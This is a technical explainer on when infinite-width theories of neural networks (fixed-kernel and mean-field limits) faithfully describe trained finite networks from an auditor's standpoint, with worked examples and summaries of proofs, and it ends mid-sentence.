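# When infinite-width theories faithfully explain trained finite neural networks

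## What an infinite-width description is and what an auditor needs from it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer tunes until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Infinite-width theories describe such networks by replacing a layer of finitely many units with an infinite population. The population is often easier to calculate with than its individual members, much as a physicist can calculate the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. But every trained network is finite, and an auditor has to explain a particular one, perhaps to find out how it will behave on inputs its developers never tried. An infinite-width description helps the auditor only where it is accurate about that network.

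### The network and its training

A neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, takes a list of numbers $x$, forms a weighted sum $w \cdot x$, and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. A layer is a set of neurons that read the same input, and its width $N$ is the number of neurons in it. For a convolutional network, the usual design for images, *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2024) takes width to be the number of channels. In a transformer, the design behind language models, width can be the size of the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to.

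Training begins with random initialization, in which the computer draws every weight independently, usually from a bell curve. Gradient descent then repeatedly computes the loss $L$, which measures how wrong the outputs are, finds the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Two runs on the same data with different random seeds end with different weights.

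Theorists often swap this procedure for one with a simpler end state. Add random noise of a fixed strength to every gradient step, and a steady pull of the weights towards zero, and the result is Langevin dynamics. If it runs long enough with small steps, the weights no longer depend on where they started. The probability of finding them at a setting $\theta$ settles to

$$p(\theta) \propto p_0(\theta)\, e^{-\beta L(\theta)},$$

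where $p_0$ is a bell-curve distribution over weights and $\beta$ sets how strongly low loss counts. This has the form of Bayesian inference, with $p_0$ as the prior belief and the exponential as the evidence, and it lets a theorist calculate the outcome of training without following the steps.

Real training is shorter and its noise has a different structure, so the substitution needs care. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove theorems about this distribution but explicitly do not claim that arbitrary training algorithms find it. Commenters under the 2026 essay *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* disagree about how much this matters. One calls ordinary stochastic gradient descent "a meaningfully different thing". Another expects the gap to seem less profound eventually, but says the work that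 would show this has yet to be done.

### One sum, two limits

The simplest network in which width causes trouble has one hidden layer and a single output:

$$f(x) = s_N \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\, \phi(w_i \cdot x).$$

Here $w_i$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $i$, $a_i$ is its outgoing weight, and $s_N$ is a prefactor that keeps the sum from growing without bound as neurons are added. The infinite-width description depends on how $s_N$ shrinks with $N$.

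At initialization the $N$ terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is about $\sqrt{N}$ in size. A prefactor of $s_N = 1/\sqrt{N}$ therefore gives an initial output of ordinary size, while $s_N = 1/N$ gives an output close to zero. Training pushes the terms in a common direction, so their changes add up. If every term changes by $\delta$, the output changes by $s_N N \delta$. To move the output by 1 with the prefactor $1/\sqrt{N}$, each term needs to change by only $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is one part in a thousand for a layer of a million neurons. With $1/N$, each term has to change by 1 however wide the layer is.

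The two prefactors lead to different infinite networks. Under $1/\sqrt{N}$, the neurons barely move, which is called lazy training. In this fixed-kernel limit, the network behaves like a kernel method with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Under $1/N$, the mean-field limit, the output is an average over neurons whose distribution changes in response to the data. This change in the hidden layer is feature learning. The maximal update parametrization (muP) extends feature learning at infinite width to deep networks and common architectures. Comparing sizes in this way shows that the limits differ, but it does not prove that a finite network converges to either one or show how fast it would.

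The same contrast appears at a fixed, modest width. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a network of three on two-dimensional inputs. The prefactor is $\alpha/N$, with $\alpha$ adjustable, and at this width $\alpha \approx 14$ would reproduce the $1/\sqrt{N}$ prefactor. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the weights grow and cluster around the three directions the smaller network uses. At $\alpha = 30$ they hardly move, although the loss still falls. An auditor who saw only the falling loss could not tell whether the weights had clustered or hardly moved.

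A parametrization is the full rule for how initial weights, output scale and learning rates change as width grows. A single trained network does not determine which rule to use. Atanasov and colleagues illustrate this by taking a convolutional image classifier of width 64 and widening it under two rules that agree exactly at that width. The wider networks do worse on test images under the NTK rule and better under muP. "The infinite-width limit of this network" is therefore undefined until someone states the rule, and anyone who offers a limit as an explanation should explain to the auditor why they chose that rule.

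The right choice may also be neither the lazy limit nor the muP limit. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) derives a single scale from lazy training to muP, based on how far the hidden representation moves. Behaviour changes smoothly along this scale at finite width, but at infinite width it jumps, because every setting short of the muP end becomes lazy. The derivation uses a three-layer linear network near its initialization, so it addresses whether features move, but not what they become.

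### Neurons as samples from a population

At initialization, the neurons of a layer are independent samples from one distribution. Training does not obviously change this. Swapping two neurons along with all their weights leaves the function unchanged, and gradient descent applies the same rule to each. In the two-layer network above, neurons affect one another only through the shared output, and each contributes about $1/N$ of that output in the mean-field scaling. Each neuron therefore responds to the population as a whole and hardly at all to any other single neuron, so the neurons are close to independent given the state of the population.

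Vaintrob (2026), in *Generalization and Infinite Width*, argues that such a theory allows neurons to cooperate and calls the opposite view a misconception. In the paper's picture, every neuron has a job, and the weight between two neurons in adjacent layers depends on their jobs and on chance. Neurons with a given job can take as input the results of particular jobs in the previous layer, so a population of neurons can carry out a logical circuit with one job for each gate. The neurons are independent only conditional on their jobs. The picture does rule out an irreplaceable neuron, since any neuron can be replaced by another with the same job.

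The feature kernel summarizes such a population:

$$K(x,x') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(w_i\cdot x)\,\phi(w_i\cdot x').$$

$K$ is large when the same neurons respond strongly to both inputs. Because $K$ is an average over samples, the law of large numbers implies that it approaches the population average as $N$ grows, and its variation across random seeds vanishes. Physicists call such a quantity an order parameter.

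Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* that two wide networks can share a kernel even when no neuron in one matches any neuron in the other. Their hidden activities then agree only after a rotation. An auditor can therefore use a kernel-level description to learn which inputs a layer treats as similar, but not to identify which neuron to inspect.

Guth and colleagues also tested the population idea on trained image classifiers. For a convolutional design with fixed spatial filters, they estimated the distribution of the learned weights and drew new weights from it. When the layers were wide enough, the resulting network's accuracy was comparable with the trained network's. They concede that the Gaussian version of their model looks too restrictive for trained networks in general. The result is good evidence that, for this design, accuracy depends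 mostly on the population. It is weaker evidence about any single prediction, because two classifiers with equal accuracy can err on different images.

Finite-width networks differ from their infinite-width limit in two ways. Finite-width variance is the part of the difference that changes with the random seed, and averaging the outputs of many networks removes it. Finite-width bias is the part that remains. Atanasov and colleagues report that averaging helps but widening the network helps more, and they conclude that bias tends to account for most of the gap. An auditor usually has one network from one seed and so faces both.

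### Faithful to which property

An explanation is faithful when it predicts a stated property of the actual network, on stated inputs, to within a stated tolerance. Let $P(x)$ be the property as measured on the network and $\hat P(x)$ the value the explanation predicts. The explanation is faithful on a set of inputs $S$ with tolerance $\varepsilon$ if $|\hat P(x) - P(x)| \le \varepsilon$ for every $x$ in $S$. If the property belongs to the whole set, as an average does, only one comparison is needed.

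Five properties come up repeatedly in audits:

1. Average loss over a distribution of inputs. This is the least demanding of the five, since errors on different inputs can offset one another and rare inputs hardly count.
2. The prediction on each individual input. An explanation that is exact on 999 inputs and off by 1 on the thousandth has a mean squared error of 0.001, and is no help to anyone whose case is the thousandth.
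3. Internal representations: which inputs a layer treats as alike, or, more strictly, what particular neurons respond to. Identical outputs do not settle this, because different hidden layers can compute the same function.
4. The effect of ablating a part, that is, of switching off a neuron or some larger component. Here the explanation has to predict the behaviour of an altered network that nobody trained.
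5. Rare outputs. If a network does something harmful on one input in a million, a test on 1,000 random inputs will miss it 99.9 percent of the time. An explanation that puts the probability at zero can still be almost perfect on average loss.

Success on the first property is easily mistaken for success on the others. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) criticizes causal scrubbing, a method for checking a proposed mechanism, for rewarding approximations that preserve the loss whether or not they match the network's actual mechanism. Theorists also want different properties. Simon and colleagues want a science of training that prioritizes accurate average-case predictions of coarse statistics over rigorous worst-case bounds. Greenspan and colleagues want limits on the effects of low-probability, potentially catastrophic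 disturbances. A theory could fully meet the first goal without helping with the second.

### The effective number of neurons

Averages over a population are reliable when many members contribute. Width is a poor guide to whether they do, as a small calculation shows. Let neuron $i$ supply a share $c_i$ of the output, with no share negative and all shares summing to 1. The effective number of neurons is

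$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i c_i^2}.$$

For 1,000 equal neurons, each share is 0.001, the squares sum to 0.001, and the effective number is 1,000. If one neuron instead carries half the output and the other 999 split the rest equally, the large neuron contributes 0.25 to the sum of squares and the others together contribute about 0.00025, so the effective number is about 4. Widening the network to a million neurons leaves the effective number at about 4 if one neuron still carries half the output.

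If each neuron's contribution varies independently between training runs by 20 percent of its own size, the output's sampling error is 20 percent divided by $\sqrt{N_{\text{eff}}}$. This is 0.6 percent for the equal layer and 10 percent for the unequal one. A population average therefore predicts the equal layer's output well for any seed, but leaves about sixteen times more uncertainty for the unequal layer, nearly all of it due to one neuron.

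The difference grows if someone shrinks the layer by keeping a random half of the neurons and doubling their outgoing weights, as one might with interchangeable samples. The equal layer still gives 1, but the unequal layer gives about 1.5 if the large neuron is kept and about 0.5 if it is dropped. The average over many such halvings is 1, even though no single halving of the unequal layer gives a value near 1.

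Ablation can also mislead an auditor. In the equal layer, removing any one neuron reduces the output by 0.1 percent. In the unequal layer, removing one particular neuron reduces it by 50 percent, and removing any other reduces it by 0.05 percent. Yet the average reduction from removing a randomly chosen neuron is 0.1 percent in both layers, because the neurons' shares of the output sum to 1 in each. An auditor who ablates ten random neurons in the unequal layer has a 99 percent chance of missing the dominant one, and would then conclude that the layer is even more redundant than the equal one.

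An outlier neuron contributes far more to the property of interest than its share of the layer, so whether a neuron is an outlier depends on the property. Suppose a neuron is inactive except on one input in 10,000, where it supplies half the output. Its average contribution is 0.005 percent, well below an equal share, so a calculation on average contributions does not reveal it. On the inputs where it is active, the effective number of neurons is about 4.

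The formula also has limits, because real contributions have both signs and can cancel. For example, shares of 5 and −4 sum to 1 but would give an "effective number" of 0.02. Extreme concentration does occur in trained language models, which contain massive activations, a handful of hidden values hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical ones.

### Idealizations and the detail they discard

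The fact that real networks are finite is not enough reason to dismiss infinite-width theory, because other explanations of networks also rely on idealizations. Saying that a network adds numbers by a certain method, or detects a certain pattern, means comparing it with a simplified model and asserting that the differences do not matter for the purpose. The most widely used tools work this way. Sparse autoencoders split a network's internal activity into a long list of candidate concepts, assuming that only a few are active at once and that each corresponds to a direction in the space of activities. Greenspan and colleagues trace the approach to compressed sensing, a branch of applied mathematics, and call its assumption of linear directions "at best a useful approximation". An infinitely wide network is another candidate idealization, with the advantage that its consequences can sometimes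 be calculated.

Vaintrob adds a more hopeful reason, which he presents as a conjecture. Two models that predict the same data well have probably found similar patterns, so the cleaner mechanisms of an infinite network may capture some of what a finite one uses.

The opposing view draws on findings from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Researchers in this field usually assume that a feature or circuit sits in a particular subset of components (locality) and matters on only a small fraction of inputs (sparsity). Simon and colleagues list both among the field's core assumptions. If they hold, the structure most worth auditing may lie in the individual neurons that a population average smooths over. Vaintrob grants much of this. He writes that real models are not close to the infinite-width limit and that a circuit may depend on one or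 a few neurons without redundancy, which would break an assumption the standard techniques need. But locality and sparsity are also idealizations, and Simon and colleagues want theory to establish when they fail.

Many theorists work from the belief that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, as a computer simulation on a grid approximates a continuous fluid. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and say that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it. In their version, finite size typically worsens performance but saves data, memory and computation. Even if that is true, it would not be enough for an audit, because a departure from the limit that barely affects performance could still be the behaviour the auditor is looking for.

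The useful question is when a description can safely leave something out, since neither side can settle the matter by pointing to what the other omits. Greenspan and colleagues take this question from physics, where renormalisation methods replace a detailed description of a system with a coarser one while tracking how the lost detail affects measurable quantities. They want to carry over separation of scales, which means that the fine details can vary within some range without materially changing the coarse behaviour. A guarantee would be that disturbances confined to the discarded part cannot change a chosen observable by more than $\varepsilon$. To get one, the auditor has to supply the observables and an error tolerance in advance, and the method has to return a reduced description and a bound on everything it neglected.

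The idea gives opposite results for the two layers above when the output is the observable and the budget is 1 percent. In the equal layer, the identity of any single neuron is fine detail, and removing it stays within budget. In the unequal layer, one neuron's effect exceeds the budget by a factor of fifty, so a description that discards its identity fails however well it matches the average. Width does not decide the question here either. Greenspan and colleagues treat width as a control that selects a network's regime, not as a scale along which to discard detail.

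Their paper is a research agenda. They expect rigorous separation of scales first in toy models and under restricted conditions, and they warn that guarantees may weaken in realistic networks. They also borrow from physics the term "dangerously irrelevant" for a feature that shrinks as the description gets coarser but still decisively affects large-scale behaviour. The bound they consider reasonably achievable is probabilistic and conditional on the coarse description being right. A strict bound on every neglected component would be stronger, and for outputs that occur once in a million inputs, the gap between the two bounds can contain all of the risk.

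## The fixed-kernel limit: what is proved and what it leaves out

With the prefactor $1/\sqrt{N}$, theorists can write the outcome of training as a formula, which is rare for neural network models. Proofs from 1994 onwards described wide networks before training, and proofs from 2018 onwards described how gradient descent changes them.

### Random wide networks are Gaussian processes

When the two-layer network has independent random weights, and its outgoing weights have mean 0 and variance 1, its output on one input is a sum of $N$ independent terms divided by $\sqrt{N}$. By the central limit theorem, this output is approximately Gaussian when $N$ is large. The outputs on any finite list of inputs are approximately jointly Gaussian for the same reason, and they become exactly so in the limit of infinite $N$. A random function with this limiting property is called a Gaussian process. A Gaussian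 process with mean zero is completely determined by its covariance function. Here the covariance of $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ is the population value of the feature kernel $K(x,x')$.

Neal (1994) derived this limit and found that the random functions can be smooth or as jagged as Brownian motion, depending on the nonlinearity and the incoming weights. Neal also found quite different effects when the weights come from non-Gaussian stable distributions, whose tails are so heavy that their variance is infinite. In a sum of such terms, the largest term remains a sizeable share of the total no matter how many terms there are. The assumption that no neuron stands out therefore comes from the choice of initial weights.

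Neal's argument established that a limit exists without giving its covariance function. In 1996 Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, calculated that function for particular nonlinearities and weight distributions. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the limit to deep networks by letting one layer after another become infinitely wide. Each layer's kernel then follows from the one below:

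$$K^{\ell+1}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u)\,\phi(v)\big],$$

where $u$ and $v$ are Gaussian with covariances taken from $K^\ell$, and $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ set the variances of the weights and of the constant added to each neuron's sum. Matthews, Hron and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, let all layers grow at once, at different rates. A newer derivation in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) isolates the role of width. If the weights are Gaussian, each layer is exactly a Gaussian process given the kernel of the layer below, even at finite width. The only approximation is to treat that kernel as fixed, when in fact its variance across seeds shrinks as $1/N$.

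Conditioning the Gaussian process on training data gives a Bayesian prediction and an error bar for any new input. Lee and Bahri's group compared these predictions with those of fully connected networks trained by gradient descent on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). As the networks widened, their accuracy approached the process's accuracy, and the process's uncertainty correlated strongly with the networks' errors. However, gradient descent differs from Bayesian conditioning, so describing it requires a second kernel.

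### The tangent kernel and why it stops moving

Suppose gradient descent takes very small steps on half the sum of squared errors over $n$ training examples. The output on any input $x$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Theta_t(x,x_j)\,\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big), \qquad \Theta_t(x,x')=\sum_{p}\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_p},$$

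where $p$ runs over all the weights. This is just the chain rule, and it holds at any width. $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a step that corrects the output on $x'$ also moves the output on $x$. In a finite network $\Theta$ depends on the random seed and changes during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that both complications disappear at infinite width.

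The two-layer network shows why. Each derivative has a factor of $1/\sqrt{N}$, so each product of two derivatives has a factor of $1/N$, and the sum over neurons becomes an average. Like the feature kernel, that average stops depending on the seed as $N$ grows.

To see why the kernel stays constant during training, write the output as $N^{-1/2}\sum_i g(\theta_i)$, where $\theta_i$ collects the weights of neuron $i$. As the comparison of the two prefactors showed, each neuron moves by only about $N^{-1/2}$. The first-order terms of the Taylor expansion add up to about

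$$N^{-1/2}\times N\times N^{-1/2} = 1,$$

while the second-order terms, which contain the square of the movement, add up to at most about

$$N^{-1/2}\times N\times N^{-1} = N^{-1/2}.$$

The curvature contributes about a thousandth as much as the slope at a million neurons. With a prefactor of $1/N$, the two contributions are the same size, so the expansion fails.

Dropping the curvature leaves the linearized network

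$$f_{\text{lin}}(x) = f_0(x) + \nabla_\theta f_0(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0),$$

which is linear in the weights but still nonlinear in the input. Its features are the gradients at initialization, and training only chooses how to combine them.

### Learning one mode at a time

A constant kernel makes training easy to solve. Collect the errors on the training set into a vector $r = f - y$ and the kernel values into an $n \times n$ matrix $\Theta$, so that $dr/dt = -\Theta r$. If $v_k$ is an eigenvector of $\Theta$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, the error along it, $r_k = v_k\cdot r$, obeys $dr_k/dt = -\lambda_k r_k$. Hence

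$$r_k(t) = e^{-\lambda_k t}\, r_k(0).$$

Take two training inputs, each with kernel value 1 with itself and 0.8 with the other. The eigenvalues are 1.8, for the mode in which both outputs rise together, and 0.2, for the mode in which they move apart. Let the targets be 1 and 0 and the initial outputs be zero. The outputs at time $t$ are

$$f(x_{1,2}) = \tfrac12\big(1-e^{-1.8t}\big) \pm \tfrac12\big(1-e^{-0.2t}\big).$$

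| Time | Error left in shared mode | Error left in difference mode | Output on $x_1$ (target 1) | Output on $x_2$ (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 17% | 82% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 10 | below 0.001% | 14% | 0.93 | 0.07 |

The network first learns what the two inputs have in common, so its output on $x_2$ moves away from the correct value before returning. Real data can spread the eigenvalues further. For a batch of 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues found leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first corresponds to an almost constant function, which a network in this limit would learn about 42 times faster than the next component.

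An auditor could read more than learning order from the solution. Suppose a new input has kernel values 0.9 with $x_1$ and 0.8 with $x_2$. At the end of training, the output on it is

$$f(x) = 0.72\,y_1 + 0.22\,y_2 + \big[f_0(x) - 0.72\,f_0(x_1) - 0.22\,f_0(x_2)\big].$$

The first two terms are the training labels' contribution to the prediction. For example, changing the label of $x_2$ from 0 to 1 would raise the output by 0.22. The bracket is the contribution of the random initialization. If the initial outputs had the kernel matrix as their covariance, the bracket would vary across seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.41. Calculating its value for a particular network requires the initial weights; without them, we know only its distribution.

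Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, compared the predicted distribution of outputs with those of 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons and trained on 128 examples. The mean and variance of the outputs followed the formulas throughout training but differed noticeably from the Bayesian predictions, so an auditor should not read this spread over seeds as a Bayesian degree of belief.

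### What the theorem assumes

The proofs depend on conditions that a practical network may not meet:

1. **Parametrization.** The initial weights are independent Gaussians, with a factor of one over the square root of the width at each layer. Lee and Xiao's group show that the result also holds in the standard parametrization once the learning rate is scaled with width.
2. **Learning rate.** Jacot and colleagues assume infinitely small steps. Lee and Xiao's group allow finite steps on squared error, as long as the rate stays below $2/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max})$, which is 1 in the two-input example.
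3. **A fixed dataset.** The number of examples is finite, and in the 2019 theorem the smallest eigenvalue must be positive. Two nearly identical inputs bring it close to zero, and if their labels differ, training takes a very long time to separate them.
4. **Fixed depth.** The number of layers does not grow with the width.
5. **Width grows last.** The theorist fixes the data and depth first and only then sends the width to infinity. Jacot and colleagues also fix the training time and widen the layers one after another. The 2019 proof widens them together and covers all training times.

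Under the 2019 conditions, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, the gap between the network and its linearization on a given input is of order $N^{-1/2}$ throughout training. This bound covers individual predictions as well as average loss, but it leaves out a constant that depends on the data and the architecture. In the group's experiments, the error fell with width and grew with dataset size. An auditor has one width and one dataset, so they cannot determine from the theorem alone whether the gap is 1 percent or 50 percent.

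Experiments can show whether a given finite network behaves like its linearization. The same group trained a modified residual network with 1,024 channels on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and found that it closely matched its linearization. They concluded that a surprising number of realistic networks may be in this regime.

### Laziness comes from output scale

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, had reached a less favourable view. They showed that multiplying a model's output by a large enough constant makes almost any model with adjustable parameters lazy, provided its initial output is near zero. Increasing width is therefore only one way to produce lazy training.

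Even a model with a single weight can be lazy if its output scale is large. Let $f(w) = \alpha(w^2-1)$, start at $w=1$, where the output is 0, and train towards a target of 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the weight has to grow by 41 percent. The linearized model reaches the target at $w=1.5$, where the true output is 1.25. With $\alpha = 100$, the weight has to grow by only 0.5 percent, and the true output at the linearized solution is 1.0025.

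For squared error, Chizat and colleagues measure the effect with

$$\kappa = \lVert f_0 - y\rVert\;\frac{\lVert D^2 f_0\rVert}{\lVert D f_0\rVert^2},$$

the distance the output has to travel times the curvature of the model, divided by its squared slope. Training is lazy when $\kappa$ is much smaller than 1. Multiplying the output by $\alpha$ multiplies the curvature by $\alpha$ and the squared slope by $\alpha^2$, so $\kappa$ falls as $1/\alpha$. In the one-weight model it equals $1/(2\alpha)$. For a two-layer network with prefactor $s_N$, they bound its average size by a multiple of

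$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N} + \frac{1}{N s_N}.$$

As the network widens, both terms vanish if $s_N = 1/\sqrt N$, but the second term stays at 1 under the mean-field scaling, $s_N = 1/N$.

Chizat and colleagues then tested whether lazy training could explain the accuracy of image classifiers on CIFAR-10. A widened VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, reached 89.7 percent test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7 percent when linearized. A widened residual network dropped from 91.0 to 56.7 percent. Older methods with fixed features had reached 82 to 84 percent. These gaps overstate how much accuracy is lost by linearizing, because the linearized networks fitted only 55 to 61 percent of their own training images. The researchers attribute this poor fit to very small eigenvalues, and they cite a purpose-built linearized network that reached 77.4 percent, still well below ordinary training.

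The two groups' experiments are compatible. Lee and Xiao's group used small learning rates and a setup close to the limit, and linearization described the result. Chizat and colleagues started from the usual training setup and found that making it lazy hurt performance. They accept that standard initialization leads to laziness as all layers become infinitely wide, but argue that the networks that perform well are far from that limit. An auditor who has a network's initial weights can check how close its training was to lazy. One measure Chizat and colleagues used is the share of neurons that are active on the same inputs before and after training, and a value near 100 percent strongly suggests linearization.

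### Hidden features that ignore the labels

The limiting kernel depends on the depth, the nonlinearity, the initial variances and the inputs, but not on the labels. Suppose two networks train on the same photos, one to name the animal and the other to tell whether the photo was taken indoors. In this limit, training doesn't change either network's hidden representations, so they contain nothing specific to either task. If the networks share a seed, their representations are identical.

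Jacot and colleagues point out that the lower layers contribute to learning because the tiny changes in their activations add up. But no single neuron stands out in its effect on the output, since removing any one hidden neuron from the two-layer network changes the output by about $1/\sqrt N$. If a real network has a neuron that learned to detect some concept because this helped fit the labels, this limit cannot describe how training produced that neuron or what removing it would do.

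### Parities: a target that fixed kernels cannot learn efficiently

For some targets, the missing features make the kernel account fail even on average loss. Let the input be $d$ bits, each $+1$ or $-1$. A $k$-sparse parity is the product of $k$ of them, so flipping any one of those $k$ bits flips the answer. A small network can compute this parity because the sum of the relevant bits takes only $k+1$ values, and a layer of $k+1$ neurons that take this sum as input can produce an output that alternates between $+1$ and $-1$ from one value to the next. For two bits, the parity is $|x_1+x_2|-1$.

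Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, gives a short proof that fixed kernels need very many examples to learn such functions. The output of a kernel method is a weighted sum of $n$ functions, one for each training input, so every possible output lies in a space of at most $n$ dimensions. The kernel and the inputs fix this space before the labels have any influence. On uniformly random inputs, the $\binom{d}{k}$ parities are mutually perpendicular functions of length 1, and an $n$-dimensional space can capture at most $n$ units of their total squared length. The mean squared error, averaged over the parities, is therefore at least $1 - n/\binom{d}{k}$. With four bits and $k=2$ there are six parities, so three examples leave an average error of at least one half. To guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on every parity, a kernel method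 needs

$$n \ge (1-\varepsilon)\binom{d}{k}.$$

For 100 bits, the binomial coefficient is 161,700 at $k=3$ and about 17 trillion at $k=10$. With $k$ fixed, it grows as a power of $d$. If $k$ grows with $d$, the requirement grows faster than any polynomial in $d$, although a network can compute the parity with only $k+1$ neurons.

For the limiting kernel of a fully connected network, the average bound applies to each parity of $k$ bits separately. The distribution of the network's initial weights is the same for every input bit, so with random training inputs the kernel's expected error is the same for every choice of $k$ bits. Another kernel might happen to suit the target parity, even if it does poorly on average.

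A network that can compute a parity may still fail to learn it. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that a one-hidden-layer network trained by gradient descent with added noise learns nothing meaningful about any fixed parity above a minimal size. The separation therefore matters only for parities that training can learn. For those, the known advantage on uniform inputs is modest. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) proves that two-layer networks trained using only the sign of each gradient need about $d^{k-1}$ examples, roughly one power of $d$ fewer than a kernel needs when $k$ is fixed.

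The gap becomes exponential in $k$ when the input distribution depends on which bits matter. Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, took an odd $k$ and drew half the examples uniformly. In the other half, the $k$ relevant bits all agree, so each of them matches the label. The first gradient step then gives some neurons large, nearly equal weights on those bits and almost none on the others. Different labels would have produced different features at this step. The output layer can combine these neurons to compute the parity. A network of width polynomial in $k$ learns the task, while a model with fixed features needs either a number of features or a weight norm that is exponential in $k$.

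*Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (Malach, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) compares what a model can learn by gradient descent with what its initial tangent kernel can learn. If the model's initial output is zero and gradient descent succeeds, the kernel must do at least slightly better than always answering zero, because otherwise the gradient vanishes and training never starts. That advantage can be tiny even when gradient descent reaches zero error. If the initial output is not zero, gradient descent can succeed even when the kernel has no advantage. The proofs use models constructed for the purpose, so they show that these gaps are possible but not that they are typical.

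Suppose an auditor is examining a network that has learned a three-bit parity of 100 uniform bits from 20,000 examples. With the same examples, the fixed-kernel explanation has an expected mean squared error of at least $1 - 20{,}000/161{,}700 \approx 0.88$, while always predicting zero gives an error of 1. Since the network's outputs equal the parity, the explanation's predictions differ from those outputs by the same error. This exceeds any reasonable tolerance for faithfulness, so the auditor can reject the explanation just by counting training examples. The argument does not cover a kernel computed from the trained weights, because that kernel already depends on the labels.

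### How researchers regard the limit now

By 2026 few theorists treated the fixed-kernel limit as a general account of trained networks. Simon and colleagues write that its lack of feature learning suggests it is "not the right one to study", and that it often predicts that networks need far more data than real ones do. They still value it as a solvable case, where theorists can calculate how an architecture favours some functions over others and predict test error from the structure of the data. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) uses it this way to show that infinitely wide convolutional networks avoid the usual steep growth in data requirements with input dimension when the target depends on small local patches.

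Fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a narrower task, may be an exception. Simon and colleagues cite evidence from 2023 and 2025 that language models stay close to linear in their weights during fine-tuning. The linear expansion then starts from the pretrained weights, so its fixed features already reflect what the model learned earlier. Favero argues, however, that near-linearity does not explain task arithmetic, the finding that adding the weight changes from separate fine-tuning runs can combine their skills. Where fine-tuning is close to linear, an auditor could trace a change in behaviour to particular fine-tuning examples, but would need another theory to explain the features learned in pretraining.

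## Limits in which neurons learn: what is proved about finite networks

A theory that explains learned features has to allow the hidden-layer weights to change during training. They change when the prefactor is $1/N$, but the linear expansion that made the fixed-kernel limit solvable then no longer holds. Theorists instead track the distribution of the neurons.

### An evolution equation for the population

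Write the two-layer network as an average,

$$f(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N g(\theta_i;x),\qquad g(\theta;x)=a\,\phi(w\cdot x),$$

where $\theta_i$ collects the weights of neuron $i$. Take half the mean squared error as the loss. Its slope with respect to one neuron's weights contains a factor $1/N$, so the learning rate has to grow in proportion to $N$ if neurons are to move at a speed that does not depend on width. With very small steps, each neuron then obeys

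$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=-\nabla_\theta U(\theta_i;\rho_t),\qquad U(\theta;\rho)=\mathbb E_x\big[(f_\rho(x)-y)\,g(\theta;x)\big].$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the distribution of neurons at time $t$, and $f_\rho$ is the average output of a population with distribution $\rho$. The other neurons affect neuron $i$ only through that average. Expanding the bracket in $U$ gives one force that pulls the neuron towards features that correlate with the target, and another that pushes it away from features the population already supplies.

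If every neuron moves with this velocity, the density of neurons changes according to

$$\frac{\partial\rho_t}{\partial t}=\nabla_\theta\cdot\big(\rho_t\,\nabla_\theta U(\theta;\rho_t)\big).$$

The same kind of equation describes dye carried by a current, except that here the current depends on where the dye is. Four groups developed this description in separate papers around 2018: Chizat and Bach; Sirignano and Spiliopoulos; Mei, Montanari and Nguyen; and Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden. Because $f_\rho$ is linear in $\rho$, the squared loss is convex in the distribution, although it is not convex in the weights. Theorists can use this convexity to prove that training can reach the lowest possible loss.

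A finite network trained in small steps on the same data also satisfies this equation, but its starting distribution is $N$ separate points, whereas the infinite network's is a smooth density. The limit's faithfulness to the finite network therefore depends on whether this small initial difference stays small during training.

### Propagation of chaos

In the physics term "propagation of chaos", "chaos" means statistical independence. The neurons are independent at initialization, but training makes them depend on one another. Propagation of chaos means that, as $N$ grows, any fixed number of neurons behave increasingly like independent draws from $\rho_t$.

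The usual proof gives every real neuron an imaginary twin that starts with the same weights but moves as it would in the infinite population. Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, show that the gap $\Delta_i$ between neuron $i$ and its twin approximately obeys

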